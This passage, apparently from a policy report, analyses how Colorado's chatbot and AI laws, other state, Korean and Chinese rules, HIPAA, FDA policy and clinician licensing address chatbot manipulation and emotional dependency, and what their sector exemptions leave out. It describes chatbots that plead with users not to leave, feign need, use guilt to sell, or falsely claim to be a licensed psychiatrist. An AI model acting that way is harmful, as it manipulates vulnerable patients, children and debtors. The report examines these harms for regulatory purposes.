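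Korea's requirement that operators of high-impact AI have a plan to protect users might otherwise have helped with dependency. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, operators were expected under the September 2025 drafts to monitor for unsafe behaviour in real time, act on feedback and compensate people for harm. A generous reading of this duty could cover a therapy chatbot that makes its patients dependent.

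The duty would rarely apply to such a chatbot even without the exemption. Park reports that the ministry's guideline limits high-impact medical devices to the highest risk class. The ministry has acknowledged that few current uses qualify, apart from highly automated self-driving cars.

The ministry's interpretation of "user" can also exclude the person most affected. If a company buys AI software to screen job applicants, the user whom the developer must protect is the company, not the applicants. By the same reasoning, if a hospital uses AI to rank patients for follow-up care, the developer's duty is to the hospital.

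The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary on the draft decree from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the Act's regulatory functions largely symbolic. As in Colorado, the law's narrow scope limits its effect on manipulation and dependency much more than its exemptions do.

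### The case for exempting supervised sectors

Exemptions may still be good policy for the duties that these laws do contain. Park argues that AI's harms vary by field and are hard to separate from each field's traditional harms, so a general AI law tends to duplicate existing rules. An AI system that misreads a scan harms a patient in much the same way as a careless radiologist does. Medical regulators already have rules and procedures for such errors, and a second set from a technology ministry might only add costs.

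Another reason is supervisors' expertise. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that South Korea's sectoral ministries should write the rules for medical and financial AI because they know the risks best. A general enforcer may also have few resources. Colorado's legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of Senate Bill 26-189, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. That seems unlikely to pay for close supervision of every hospital, insurer and bank in the state.

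A general duty to explain automated decisions could also undermine a banking duty that protects the public. Suppose a bank's software flags a customer for possible money laundering and the bank closes her account. If she is a criminal, a full explanation could alert her to the investigation.

Conflicts like this one can be resolved without exempting the whole organisation, though. Colorado excludes anti-money-laundering controls from its definition of a consequential decision and doesn't require any explanation that would compromise them. Where its notice or correction duties conflict with federal health privacy law, the federal law prevails. Colorado could have relied on that rule for hospitals and still required them to explain their other decisions.

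Under the rule for creditors, one notice can satisfy both laws, which also avoids duplication without losing a protection. This takes more work than an exemption because somebody has to compare the two sets of requirements, but the comparison will reveal anything that is missing.

### Does supervision for one purpose cover another?

A supervisor's expertise helps only if the supervisor looks for the harm and has the power to stop it. A bank examiner might review thousands of loan files without reading a single chatbot transcript. Expertise in lending also doesn't necessarily help the examiner notice signs that a customer is emotionally dependent on a chatbot, such as no longer seeing friends.

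Park's argument about traditional harms is therefore weaker for dependency than for misread scans. People become attached to a chatbot partly because of its warmth, which has little to do with medicine or banking. Park recommends separating the rules for AI systems from the rules for products and services that use them. Under that approach, a rule about how warm or clingy a chatbot may be could apply in every sector, while medical regulators would still decide whether a therapy works.

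Sectoral supervisors could also regulate manipulation and emotional dependency if legislators gave them the power. Alongside its exemption for insurers, Senate Bill 26-189 lets the state insurance commissioner write new rules on the notices and disclosures that insurers give consumers. That is a sensible use of an expert supervisor, but the power doesn't cover what a chatbot may say to keep a customer talking.

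The main strength of the older regimes is that they often contain broad standards as well as specific rules. A doctor's duty of care or a ban on unfair practices can apply to a technology that nobody imagined when the standard was written. So a banking rule may apply to chatbots even if it doesn't mention them. But supervisors and courts often apply broad standards only after someone complains, and people who are attached to a chatbot may be slow to complain about it.

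## Whom do the chatbot laws exempt?

Chatbot laws regulate conversation, so they address manipulation and dependency more directly than general AI laws do. By September 2026, twelve US states had laws on companion chatbots. One of them, Colorado's House Bill 26-1263, treats the three supervised sectors differently. The text that the House passed excludes health-care chatbots unconditionally, school tools only if they meet a condition, and banks' chatbots only through a general clause on customer service.

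These exclusions matter more for children than for adults, because Colorado's duty on emotional dependence protects only minors.

### What the state laws require

The state laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Many also limit rewards for continued use and chatbot behaviour that fosters emotional dependence, but these limits mostly protect minors.

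New York's 2025 law on AI companions, one of the earliest, requires disclosure and a crisis protocol for users of all ages, and little else. California's SB 243, another early law from 2025, adds break reminders and limits on sexual content for minors, but legislators removed a proposed limit on unpredictable rewards before passing it. New York's S9051B, the law against feigned sadness that the governor signed on 28 October 2026, targets attachment more directly.

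The House text of the Colorado General Assembly's bill gives operators modest duties to adults. An operator must disclose that the service is AI at the start of each day's first conversation, whenever the user asks, and at least every three hours in a long conversation (or continuously on screen). It must refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service. It may not knowingly or recklessly claim that the chatbot's output comes from a licensed health, legal or mental health professional, or is equivalent to a professional's services. Of the rules for adults, only this last one restricts a form of manipulation, since claiming false authority is a way to persuade people without giving reasons.

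Minors get much more protection. An operator must take measures against responses that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". The House text gives three examples of what to prevent: claims to be human or sentient, romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor.

This duty concerns what the chatbot says, not whether the child becomes dependent. It would probably cover a companion app that begs a child not to leave, but not the "one more thing" reply from the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, because that reply does not simulate dependence. The duty also does not clearly restrict a chatbot that is simply warm, patient and available all night.

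The House text's limit on rewards is also narrow. It prohibits points or similar rewards "at unpredictable intervals" if the operator intends them to increase engagement. It would allow a badge for every seventh consecutive day of use, because that interval is predictable. The legislature's summary of the enacted law describes the ban without mentioning intervals, so the final version may be broader.

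The protections for minors depend on the operator knowing who is a minor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), draft rules that the attorney general filed in August, would bar operators from relying only on a user's own statement of age. Operators could not treat a user as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive age check. They would also have to revise their estimate when new evidence appears, such as a user's repeated mentions of high school.

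### How Colorado's exclusions changed

The definition of a "conversational artificial intelligence service" contains the exclusions, so none of the law's duties apply to an excluded chatbot. The list of exclusions changed at each stage.

As introduced in February 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* excluded features inside other software, with no condition about emotional dependence. This could have exempted a companion character inside a shopping or banking app. The April House text dropped this exclusion and had eleven others, of which only the one for schools mentioned emotional companionship or dependence.

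In May, the Senate's business committee adopted amendment L.019, which restored the exclusion for features inside other software but added the school clause's condition that the feature not be "a conversational artificial intelligence service". This was an improvement on the February version, but read literally, the clause is circular because it is part of the definition of that term. A sensible court would probably apply the exclusion only to features that don't mainly simulate human conversation, but the main definition already leaves those features out.

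The same amendment made two other changes that affect supervised sectors:

- **The definition of operator.** The House text covered whoever makes a chatbot publicly available or controls access to it. The Colorado General Assembly's amendment covers anyone who develops a chatbot and makes it publicly available, and anyone who offers one to a consumer. A school that buys a chatbot and gives it to pupils would be an operator even though it developed nothing.
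- **Voice assistants.** The House excluded assistants on consumer devices only if they could not "maintain" dialogue about suicide or self-harm. The Senate changed the word to "encourage", so an assistant that can discuss suicide may now qualify.

The governor signed the bill on 29 May. According to the Colorado General Assembly's record, the Senate adopted five more amendments after L.019, one in committee and four on the floor. The draft rules cite the enacted clauses on narrow topics, business tools, video games, school tools and software features by the same numbers as the House list with L.019 added. The two health clauses came between the ones on video games and school tools, so they very probably survived. But the later amendments could have changed the wording of the health clauses or the customer-service clause. The worked example below uses the House wording for these clauses.

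### The hospital's chatbot

Two clauses exempt software that hospitals use. One excludes software "used by a covered entity or business associate of covered entity" under HIPAA, and the other excludes software used by an entity subject to Colorado's Health Care Availability Act, a statute on medical malpractice claims. Neither clause has a condition, so a chatbot that comforts patients every evening is exempt, just as an appointment scheduler is.

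Together, the clauses exempt more than hospitals. HIPAA's covered entities include health insurers, so an insurer could offer a companion chatbot to lonely elderly members without having to meet the law's requirements. Some therapists are not covered by HIPAA because they never bill insurers electronically, but the malpractice statute would probably bring them within the second clause.

An adult patient would lose the disclosure that she is talking to AI, the crisis protocol and the ban on passing off the chatbot as a professional. Losing the crisis protocol matters most if the hospital has no equivalent, though most hospitals have some procedure for suicidal patients. Lifting the ban on claiming professional authority may be reasonable, because a hospital can truthfully tell patients that its clinicians endorse the chatbot.

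A fifteen-year-old patient also loses every protection the law gives minors. A separate Colorado law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), restricts therapists' use of AI with clients. It may cover some of what the chatbot does, but a friendly message about how she slept is not clearly therapy.

The health clause is also unclear when a developer sells one chatbot to several customers. It excludes a software application that a covered entity uses, without clearly limiting the exclusion to that entity's own patients. Under a literal reading, the start-up could sell its companion app to one clinic and argue that the law no longer covers the app for anyone. Courts would probably reject this argument because it would let any operator escape the law with a single sale. Replacing "that is used by a covered entity" with "to the extent that a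 covered entity offers it to its patients" would settle the question.

### The bank's chatbot

The House text excludes software "primarily designed to provide commerce-related or transactional assistance", and gives product and service recommendations, payments, customer support and customer service as examples. It doesn't mention banks, but a chatbot that explains a repayment plan, takes a payment and suggests a consolidation loan fits this description well.

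Whether the exclusion covers a chatbot that comforts customers in debt depends on the word "primarily". If the bank's chatbot mostly handles balances and payment dates but also asks anxious customers how they are coping, it is probably still designed primarily for customer service. If the bank advertises a companion for people under financial stress, and most conversations concern loneliness or shame, the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Many real chatbots will fall between these cases, and the draft rules interpret five of the exclusions but not this one.

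Two nearby clauses are stricter than the customer-service clause. One excludes a chatbot limited to a narrow topic, such as the draft rules' example of a billing question, only if it can't produce sexual content or maintain a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. The other sets a similar condition for voice assistants. But a bank's chatbot that can discuss suicide can still be excluded under the customer-service clause, which has no such condition. If a customer tells an excluded chatbot that his debts make him want to die, the chatbot law doesn't require the bank to refer him to a crisis service.

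The February version of the bill would have helped the bank even more. Under the Senate's amendment, the exclusion for software features doesn't cover a companion character inside the bank's app if the bank designed it for companionship. But each exclusion applies independently, so the bank could still argue that the character is primarily a customer-service tool. The amendment's condition does little if the unconditional customer-service exclusion covers the same character.

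### The school's chatbot and the start-up's

The school clause exempts tools that support specific and limited instructional, administrative, accessibility or "student support" purposes in a school setting. A wellbeing chatbot could count as student support, but one built to comfort pupils would probably not meet the clause's condition.

The draft rules also weaken the school's other argument, that a service for enrolled pupils is not open to the general public. They treat a chatbot as accessible to the general public if consumers can reach it through a product or service, even behind a login or paywall. They exclude tools used internally by a workforce, but pupils aren't employees.

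The start-up fits none of the exclusions, so it must meet every duty for every user. An exemption is therefore valuable to a competitor. The House text set a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each unlawful output separately. Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), a press release from a group that supported the bill, gives the signed act's penalty as $20,000 per violation.

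| Chatbot | Does an exclusion apply? | Duties that fall away for an adult | Duties that fall away for a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's chatbot for discharged patients | Yes, with no condition | AI disclosure, crisis protocol, ban on claiming professional authority | The same three, plus limits on rewards, sexual content and simulated dependence, and privacy tools |
| Bank's chatbot, mainly for payments and support | Probably, under the customer-service clause | The same as for the hospital | The same as for the hospital |
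| Bank's chatbot, mainly for comfort | Probably not | None | None |
| School's comforting chatbot | Probably not | None | None |
| School's homework tool, not designed for companionship | Yes, while it meets the condition | The same as for the hospital | The same as for the hospital |
| Start-up's companion app | No | None | None |

A pupil who confides in her school's chatbot therefore has more protection than she would if a hospital offered her the same software. The risk to her doesn't seem to justify this difference, since a child in hospital is probably at least as vulnerable as a child at school and may well trust the hospital more.

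### What counts as designed for dependence?

The condition in the school and feature clauses is only as effective as the test for the word "designed". The Colorado Department of Law proposes a test that considers all the circumstances, not just the company's intentions.

To decide whether a chatbot simulates companionship, the department would consider whether it has humanlike features such as a name, avatar, backstory and personalised dialogue, and whether it can recall past conversations. It would also ask whether the operator's training and deployment "prioritized, promoted, or failed to address" flattery, simulated empathy and continual validation. The words "failed to address" matter most, because under them a company could fail the test by neglecting a known problem.

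Under the draft rules, the department would judge whether a service encourages dependence by looking for features that raise emotional intensity from one session to the next or draw users back for reassurance. It would also ask whether the service has safeguards, such as prompts to contact real people, and whether the operator tests them, keeps them effective after model updates and promptly fixes weaknesses. Operators would therefore have to keep meeting the condition about design. A school tool, for example, could qualify when the school buys it and stop qualifying after an update that makes it encourage more dependence.

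The evidence supports some of these factors more than others. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, warmth mattered much more than memory. A maths tutor that remembers which kind of fraction a pupil got wrong last week has one of the listed features, although its memory has little to do with friendship. That alone shouldn't disqualify the tutor, because the department would weigh all the factors together. But a school can't be sure in advance, and this uncertainty is a drawback of conditional exemptions.

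Operators might also argue that the rules go beyond the statute. The phrase "designed to encourage emotionally dependent interaction" most naturally describes a purpose, and a tool's purpose may not have changed just because its safeguards stopped working in June. The department could reply that releasing an update is a design decision. That reply is persuasive for updates that an operator chooses and tests, but weaker when a supplier changes the underlying model without telling the operator.

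The draft rules are intended to take effect on 1 January 2027, along with the law's main duties. The Colorado Attorney General's Office took comments on them until 26 October 2026, so the factors could still change before the rules take effect.

In practice, it is hard to find out who is relying on an exclusion. The House text doesn't require an excluded operator to register or explain why it qualifies, and excluded services don't file the annual report on suicide protocols. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Fiscal Note* (2026), the law provides no new funding, and the Department of Law is expected to absorb the work of collecting and publishing the reports. The department would probably discover a wrongly classified school chatbot only after a parent complained.

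### Exclusions in California, New York and China

A chatbot law does not need a health exclusion like Colorado's. California's SB 243 and New York's 2025 law do not exempt health-care organisations, banks or schools as such. They define the regulated chatbot more narrowly than Colorado does and exclude certain functions.

| Law | Health care | Finance | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado House Bill 26-1263 (House text, with Senate amendment L.019) | Excluded if a covered entity uses the chatbot | Excluded if the chatbot is primarily for commerce or customer service | Excluded if the tool is not designed for companionship or dependence |
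| California SB 243 (2025) | No exclusion by sector | Excluded if the bot is used only for customer service or certain business purposes | No exclusion by sector |
| New York AI companion law (2025) | No exclusion by sector | Excluded if a business uses the system solely for customer service | No exclusion by sector |

The difference between "primarily" in Colorado's law and "only" or "solely" in California's and New York's matters to the bank. A chatbot that mostly handles payments but sometimes consoles customers can be primarily a customer-service tool, but not solely one. California and New York therefore make it harder to add companionship to a service tool without taking on the duties of a companion chatbot.

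The laws' definitions create other gaps. New York's definition covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A hospital's chatbot that was warm but forgot each conversation would probably fall outside the law even without an exemption, so memory is a poor test for coverage.

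Broad coverage also protects users less when the duties are limited. SB 243 covers a hospital's companion chatbot, but it imposes no general duty to prevent emotional dependence in adults or children. A fifteen-year-old patient in California gets disclosure, reminders to take breaks, a crisis protocol and protection from sexual images, but little protection from a chatbot that tells her it can't bear her leaving.

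China has gone furthest in regulating dependency for adults. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI. The draft defined its scope by function, covering services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with the public, and did not exempt hospitals, banks or schools as a class. It barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. It also required them to be able to recognise signs of dependence and intervene, and to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

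A rule against obstructing users who try to leave a chat could apply to the "one more thing" reply, which Colorado's ban on simulated dependence would probably not cover. But recognising dependence requires a provider to monitor people's emotions closely, which is a serious intrusion when they are discussing debt or illness. Colorado's approach requires little protection for adults, and therefore much less monitoring of them.

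### Who asked for a narrower law?

Companies have mostly asked Colorado to keep ordinary business software out of the law. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, told the Department of Law that the act mainly concerns companion-style services marketed to consumers. It asked for rules clarifying that general-purpose productivity tools, enterprise tools and customer-service functions don't primarily simulate human conversation. It argued that the law's scope should match the risk.

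That principle is sound, and it supports part of what NetChoice wants. Estimating the age of everyone who uses a program that checks invoices would collect personal data for almost no benefit. Exempting general-purpose assistants is harder to justify, because many people turn to them for emotional support, and the ChatGPT trial also linked dependence to long impersonal conversations. If a law's scope is meant to follow the risk, it should depend on how people use a chatbot as well as how a company markets it.

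The draft rules are closer to this view than to NetChoice's. The department would decide whether something is a business tool by considering whether its interface is generally available to any consumer, who it is marketed to, and whether business functions control its design. An assistant that anyone can open on a phone would have trouble meeting this test, even if its maker calls it a productivity tool.

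The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) lists the positions groups took at the Senate committee hearing on 5 May. Children's Hospital Colorado asked for amendments. Mothers Against Media Addiction, the National Parents Union and several other campaigners opposed the bill, while the Colorado PTA, the Boys & Girls Clubs and Healthier Colorado supported it. The summary names no technology company among the speakers, so the split was largely among groups that work with children. It doesn't include the groups' arguments, and opposition from parents' groups doesn't show that they wanted weaker duties, since campaigners often oppose a bill because they think it does too little.

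### Should the school condition apply to hospitals?

The simplest way to close the gap for child patients is to copy the school condition into the health clauses. A hospital's scheduling assistant would stay exempt because it isn't designed for companionship, but the chatbot that comforts patients after discharge would have the same duties as the start-up's app. This wouldn't require a new regulator or a judgement about whether medical rules are equivalent, because the exemption would depend on the feature that creates the risk.

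Colorado's duties wouldn't prohibit a therapy chatbot from using a kind tone. Hospitals could object that warmth is sometimes part of treatment and that a chatbot that sounds cold may lose the patients who need it. But the chatbot could still ask a teenager how she feels, remember her answer and suggest a breathing exercise. It would have to disclose that it is AI, and it couldn't pretend to need her or discourage her from talking to her parents. A good clinician would want the same things anyway.

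Some chatbot duties do conflict with hospital practice. Medical law may require a hospital to keep a record that a minor wants the chatbot to forget. The House text gives minors control over whether the chatbot retains information to personalise later conversations, which leaves room for the hospital to keep the record for clinical purposes. A hospital that already has a patient's date of birth has no need to estimate age, so a verified record could count as compliance with that duty. These adjustments are small compared with removing every duty.

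For adults, copying the condition would achieve much less. The bank's debt chatbot and the hospital's comforting one would have to disclose that they are AI and refer suicidal users for help, but neither would have a duty to avoid fostering dependence. The likely reason is that legislators are reluctant to decide for adults which relationships are good for them, and someone who knowingly chooses an AI companion may be better off with it. That reason is weaker when the chatbot comes with another service. A patient discharged from hospital didn't go looking for a companion, and a customer in debt was probably trying to sort out a payment plan. A legislature could leave chosen companions alone and still prohibit hospitals and banks from having chatbots pretend to need adults in order to keep them talking.

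## Does health regulation reach dependency and manipulation?

Health regulation would rarely stop a chatbot from making a patient dependent. Colorado's chatbot law leaves the hospital's chatbot to four other bodies of law: HIPAA, medical device law, professional licensing and a new state law on AI in psychotherapy. HIPAA protects the patient's data, and its marketing rule is the closest it comes to restricting manipulation. The FDA could treat dependency as a safety problem, but only in products that their makers intend for a medical purpose. Professional licensing includes a duty that fits dependency well, but it applies only to clinicians. The psychotherapy law exempts wellness tools.

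### HIPAA and the patient's data

HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets a hospital use a patient's information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking her. Most other uses need her written authorisation. The Security Rule requires the hospital to assess and reduce risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic records. Neither rule concerns the tone or purpose of what a chatbot tells the patient, so the hospital's chatbot could tell her every night that it will be lonely when she logs off without breaking either rule, as long as nobody else sees the conversation.

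The marketing rule is more relevant. A hospital generally needs written authorisation before using health information for marketing, which means a communication that encourages someone to buy or use a product or service. Suppose the chatbot has access to a patient's record, which shows that she has slept badly since her husband died. If a supplement company pays the hospital to have the chatbot recommend its pills to her, the hospital must get her authorisation first, and the form must disclose the payment. The rule's exemption for face-to-face conversations doesn't cover chatbot messages.

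HIPAA usually doesn't count a recommendation as marketing if the chatbot is recommending the hospital's own sleep clinic and no outside company pays for it. Once the patient has signed an authorisation, the marketing rule doesn't stop the chatbot from using guilt or false urgency to sell her the pills, because the rule covers the use of her data and not the sales technique. The rule also doesn't cover a chatbot that sells nothing and only tries to prolong the conversation.

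A stricter data rule might not reduce persuasion much either, since personal information added little to it in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

HIPAA could still help indirectly. A company that runs a hospital's chatbot is a business associate, and its contract must limit what it does with identifiable conversations. It generally can't study them to make its own consumer app harder to stop using, though it may be able to use de-identified ones. Patients also have a right to see their records, and parents can usually see a child's. A mother who read three months of transcripts might notice that her son had stopped mentioning his friends, but only if the hospital kept the transcripts in his record and she thought to ask for them.

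None of this usually applies if the patient downloads the start-up's version of the same chatbot herself.

### When does a chatbot count as a medical device?

The FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use. The legal definition of a device covers products meant to affect the structure or a function of the body, as well as those meant for disease. In 2016 Congress removed some software from that definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a non-binding policy revised in January, shows how much the agency's authority depends on the maker's wording.

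| What the maker claims | How the policy treats it |
|---|---|
| The software helps people relax or manage stress | A wellness claim, and software with only such claims is not a device |
| The software tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | A wellness claim that mentions a condition, which the FDA leaves alone if the product is low risk |
| The product helps treat an anxiety disorder | Not a wellness claim, so device rules can apply |

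Companies can sell companion chatbots without making medical claims. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), they design these chatbots for entertainment, relationships, emotional well-being and eldercare. If a company markets an app as a friend for lonely widowers and doesn't mention a disease, the FDA probably has no authority over it, however attached its users become.

When a product does mention a condition, its treatment under the policy depends on whether it is low risk. A product is not low risk if it is invasive or implanted, or if it involves a technology that may endanger people without specific controls, "such as risks from lasers or radiation exposure". The examples of riskier products are sunlamps, implants, lasers, nerve stimulators and a test that needs a blood sample, which can all injure the body but cannot make someone lonely. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy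 FDA-approved?*, a status tracker on a mental health app's website, points out that the policy never mentions AI. The law firm Covington, in *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), expects the revision to help some wearables and sensors but finds parts of it ambiguous.

The FDA could read its policy more strictly and decide that a chatbot that simulates attachment needs specific controls, since the policy names lasers and radiation only as examples of technologies that do. That would affect an app that claims to help people live well with anxiety, but probably not one that claims only to relieve stress, because the statute excludes such software from the device definition whatever its risk.

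The revision might also deny wellness status to some chatbots, because it excludes products whose "labeling, advertising, user interface, or functionality" includes things like references to specific diseases or treatment guidance. A generative chatbot sold for stress may well discuss depression and suggest treatments, and its conversation is arguably part of its functionality. But the exclusion appears in a passage about sensors that estimate things like blood pressure, and the same policy allows some claims about living with anxiety, so it's unclear whether the FDA would apply it to a conversation.

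The intended-use test is useful because without it the FDA might have to review diaries, meditation recordings and anything else people use to feel better. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) links the popularity of chatbots to loneliness, a shortage of providers and the cost of care. Requiring a clinical trial for every supportive app would take some of these apps away from people who have little other support.

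But the test also creates a poor incentive to avoid health claims. A company that promises to treat depression has to show that its chatbot works, while one that promises friendship doesn't have to show anything, even if its chatbot causes more dependency.

### What the FDA's advisers said about dependence

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. The committee discussed a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot that gives therapy at home to adults with major depression who aren't seeing a therapist. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI tools.

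The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) shows that the committee took dependence more seriously than FDA staff did in their presentation. The staff's examples of the hazards of AI therapy were missed crises, misread symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content. Committee members added overuse and dependence, and wanted manufacturers to track patterns of use after release and warn patients about excessive use.

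The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that developers could monitor and limit screen time and remind patients that treatment lasts for a set period. Committee members also worried that patients who treat a chatbot as human could form "parasocial" relationships with it, one-sided attachments like those people form with celebrities. For children, they wanted more caution, including strict limits on use, continuous clinician oversight and large paediatric trials.

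If the FDA adopted this advice, the makers of therapy chatbots would have a stronger duty to adults than any in Colorado's chatbot law. A manufacturer that has to watch for overuse will probably notice a patient who talks to its chatbot for five hours a day. But the advice doesn't bind the agency and covers only medical devices.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether wellness apps should stay outside FDA device regulation. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, argued that well-designed wellness products are low risk and that existing FDA policy already deals with the main dangers. The company's consumer app, Ash, supports people with stress and relationship problems, and repeatedly tells them that it can't diagnose them and that they must pair it with professional care. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organisation NCHR, replied in effect that the categories overlap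 and that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices.

Zuckerman's argument is more convincing for dependency. A disclaimer may stop someone from mistaking an app for a doctor, but in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot's warmth increased attachment, and a disclaimer does not change that warmth. Dave's proposal would need a change in the law, though, at least for companions whose makers say nothing about health.

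### No mental health chatbot has FDA authorisation

The FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The briefing also reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up review of their chatbots, but the designation doesn't guarantee authorisation.

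The FDA has cleared digital treatments for psychiatric conditions, but none of them is conversational AI. Moen counts four since 2024, including Motivista, which the agency cleared in July 2026 for some symptoms of schizophrenia. As the FDA's staff told the committee, rules for such treatments already require software validation, hazard analysis, labelling and well-controlled clinical trials. A therapy chatbot could face similar requirements, which the FDA could use to demand evidence about dependence, but no maker of such a chatbot has had to provide that evidence so far.

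Some products may be reaching patients by another route. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA (2026) lets selected manufacturers offer devices to patients in a Medicare programme for chronic conditions while the agency is still evaluating them. The manufacturers must report real-world data. The first participant, in July 2026, was a glucose-monitoring company. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a health news item, names two behavioural health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, among four that will deploy products without standard authorisation. If that account is right, the FDA may know of chatbots in clinical use even though it has authorised none.

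The FDA is still working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on them (FDA, 2026), and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the paper received hundreds of comments. Covington (2026) explains that the paper would rank risk on two scales: how much the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and what happens when someone relies on an incorrect output.

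The second scale suits a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, but it fits dependency badly. Suppose a chatbot gives a depressed man accurate and kind advice every night for a year, and he gradually stops calling his brother. Unless the FDA also counts harm from accurate outputs, a careful manufacturer could complete the risk assessment without considering his isolation.

### Therabot and the value of attachment

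Some attachment to a therapy chatbot is probably useful. The best evidence comes from Therabot, a chatbot that Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth College built for treatment. The team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but the models gave unsafe or ineffective answers. The team then wrote its own training conversations, based on cognitive behavioural therapy.

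In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues assigned 210 adults either to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. They had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those who used Therabot, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns about weight and body shape by 19%.

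These percentages overstate the chatbot's effect because people on the waiting list also improved. Scores on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is still large enough to matter to a patient.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the trial about ordinary chatbots. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, and the FDA's advisers doubted that they were the right comparison group. Jacobson also told the advisers that his team monitored all the messages in near real time and intervened when necessary. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by clinical staff, and a wellness app may not have that supervision.

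Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their "therapeutic alliance" with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. Psychologists generally divide this alliance into three parts: agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on the tasks, and an emotional bond. In human therapy, patients with a stronger alliance tend to have better results, so a therapy chatbot that users couldn't bond with might not work.

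A companion chatbot can offer the same bond without any goals or tasks. Whether the bond comes with goals and tasks seems the most useful way to tell therapeutic attachment from harmful attachment. Jacobson told the committee that a bond is to be expected, but that a well-designed system should direct it towards treatment rather than companionship. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients whose relationships with AI tools undermined his efforts to get them to spend more time with people.

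A clinician could look at how the patient's life outside the conversations is changing. If a man with social anxiety practises a phone call with the chatbot on Monday and calls his brother on Tuesday, the bond is helping him. If he instead tells the chatbot on Tuesday that he no longer needs to call anyone, it has become a substitute for that contact. Heavy use can accompany either pattern, so it could be a reason to check but wouldn't show which one is present.

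The Therabot trial can't show how often the second pattern occurs, because it measured symptoms, use and alliance but not how hard people found it to stop using the chatbot. A trial of a therapy chatbot could easily include the questions on dependence from the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, and the FDA could ask for them.

### The duties of licensed clinicians

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by continuing. It also forbids them to exploit clients. Many state licensing boards enforce these or similar standards, so a human therapist who told a client that she would be heartbroken if he left could lose her licence.

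This is the closest health regulation comes to addressing the harm of dependency, but a chatbot holds no licence that could be revoked. If a psychologist prescribes the hospital's chatbot and follows the patient's progress, her own duties probably require her to act when she sees signs of dependence. If the hospital's patient-experience department sends the chatbot to everyone it discharges, there may be no responsible clinician and nobody reading the conversations.

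Licensing laws restrict one form of manipulation, false claims to professional authority. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from using terms that imply a health-care licence. Licensing boards can enforce it, and it has no exception for hospitals. However, a chatbot that says it is software can comply with AB 489 and still plead with a patient not to end the conversation.

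Pennsylvania is testing a broader theory. In May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the state accuses the company itself of practising medicine without a licence, so it can ask for an injunction without proving that a patient was harmed. No court had ruled against the company when the newsletter appeared. A win for Pennsylvania would discourage impersonation, but it wouldn't protect someone attached to a character that never mentions medicine.

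### Colorado's law on AI in psychotherapy

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), which took effect on 12 August 2026, is meant to keep human therapists in charge of therapy. It covers anyone who may lawfully provide psychotherapy in the state, and licensing boards can discipline those who break it.

Therapists may use AI for paperwork and for tasks such as keeping notes or tracking a client's progress, if they take responsibility for reviewing the output. They may not let AI engage in "therapeutic communication" with a client unless the therapist takes part in real time, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Recording or transcribing a session with AI requires the client's written consent, and a client who refuses must still get treatment.

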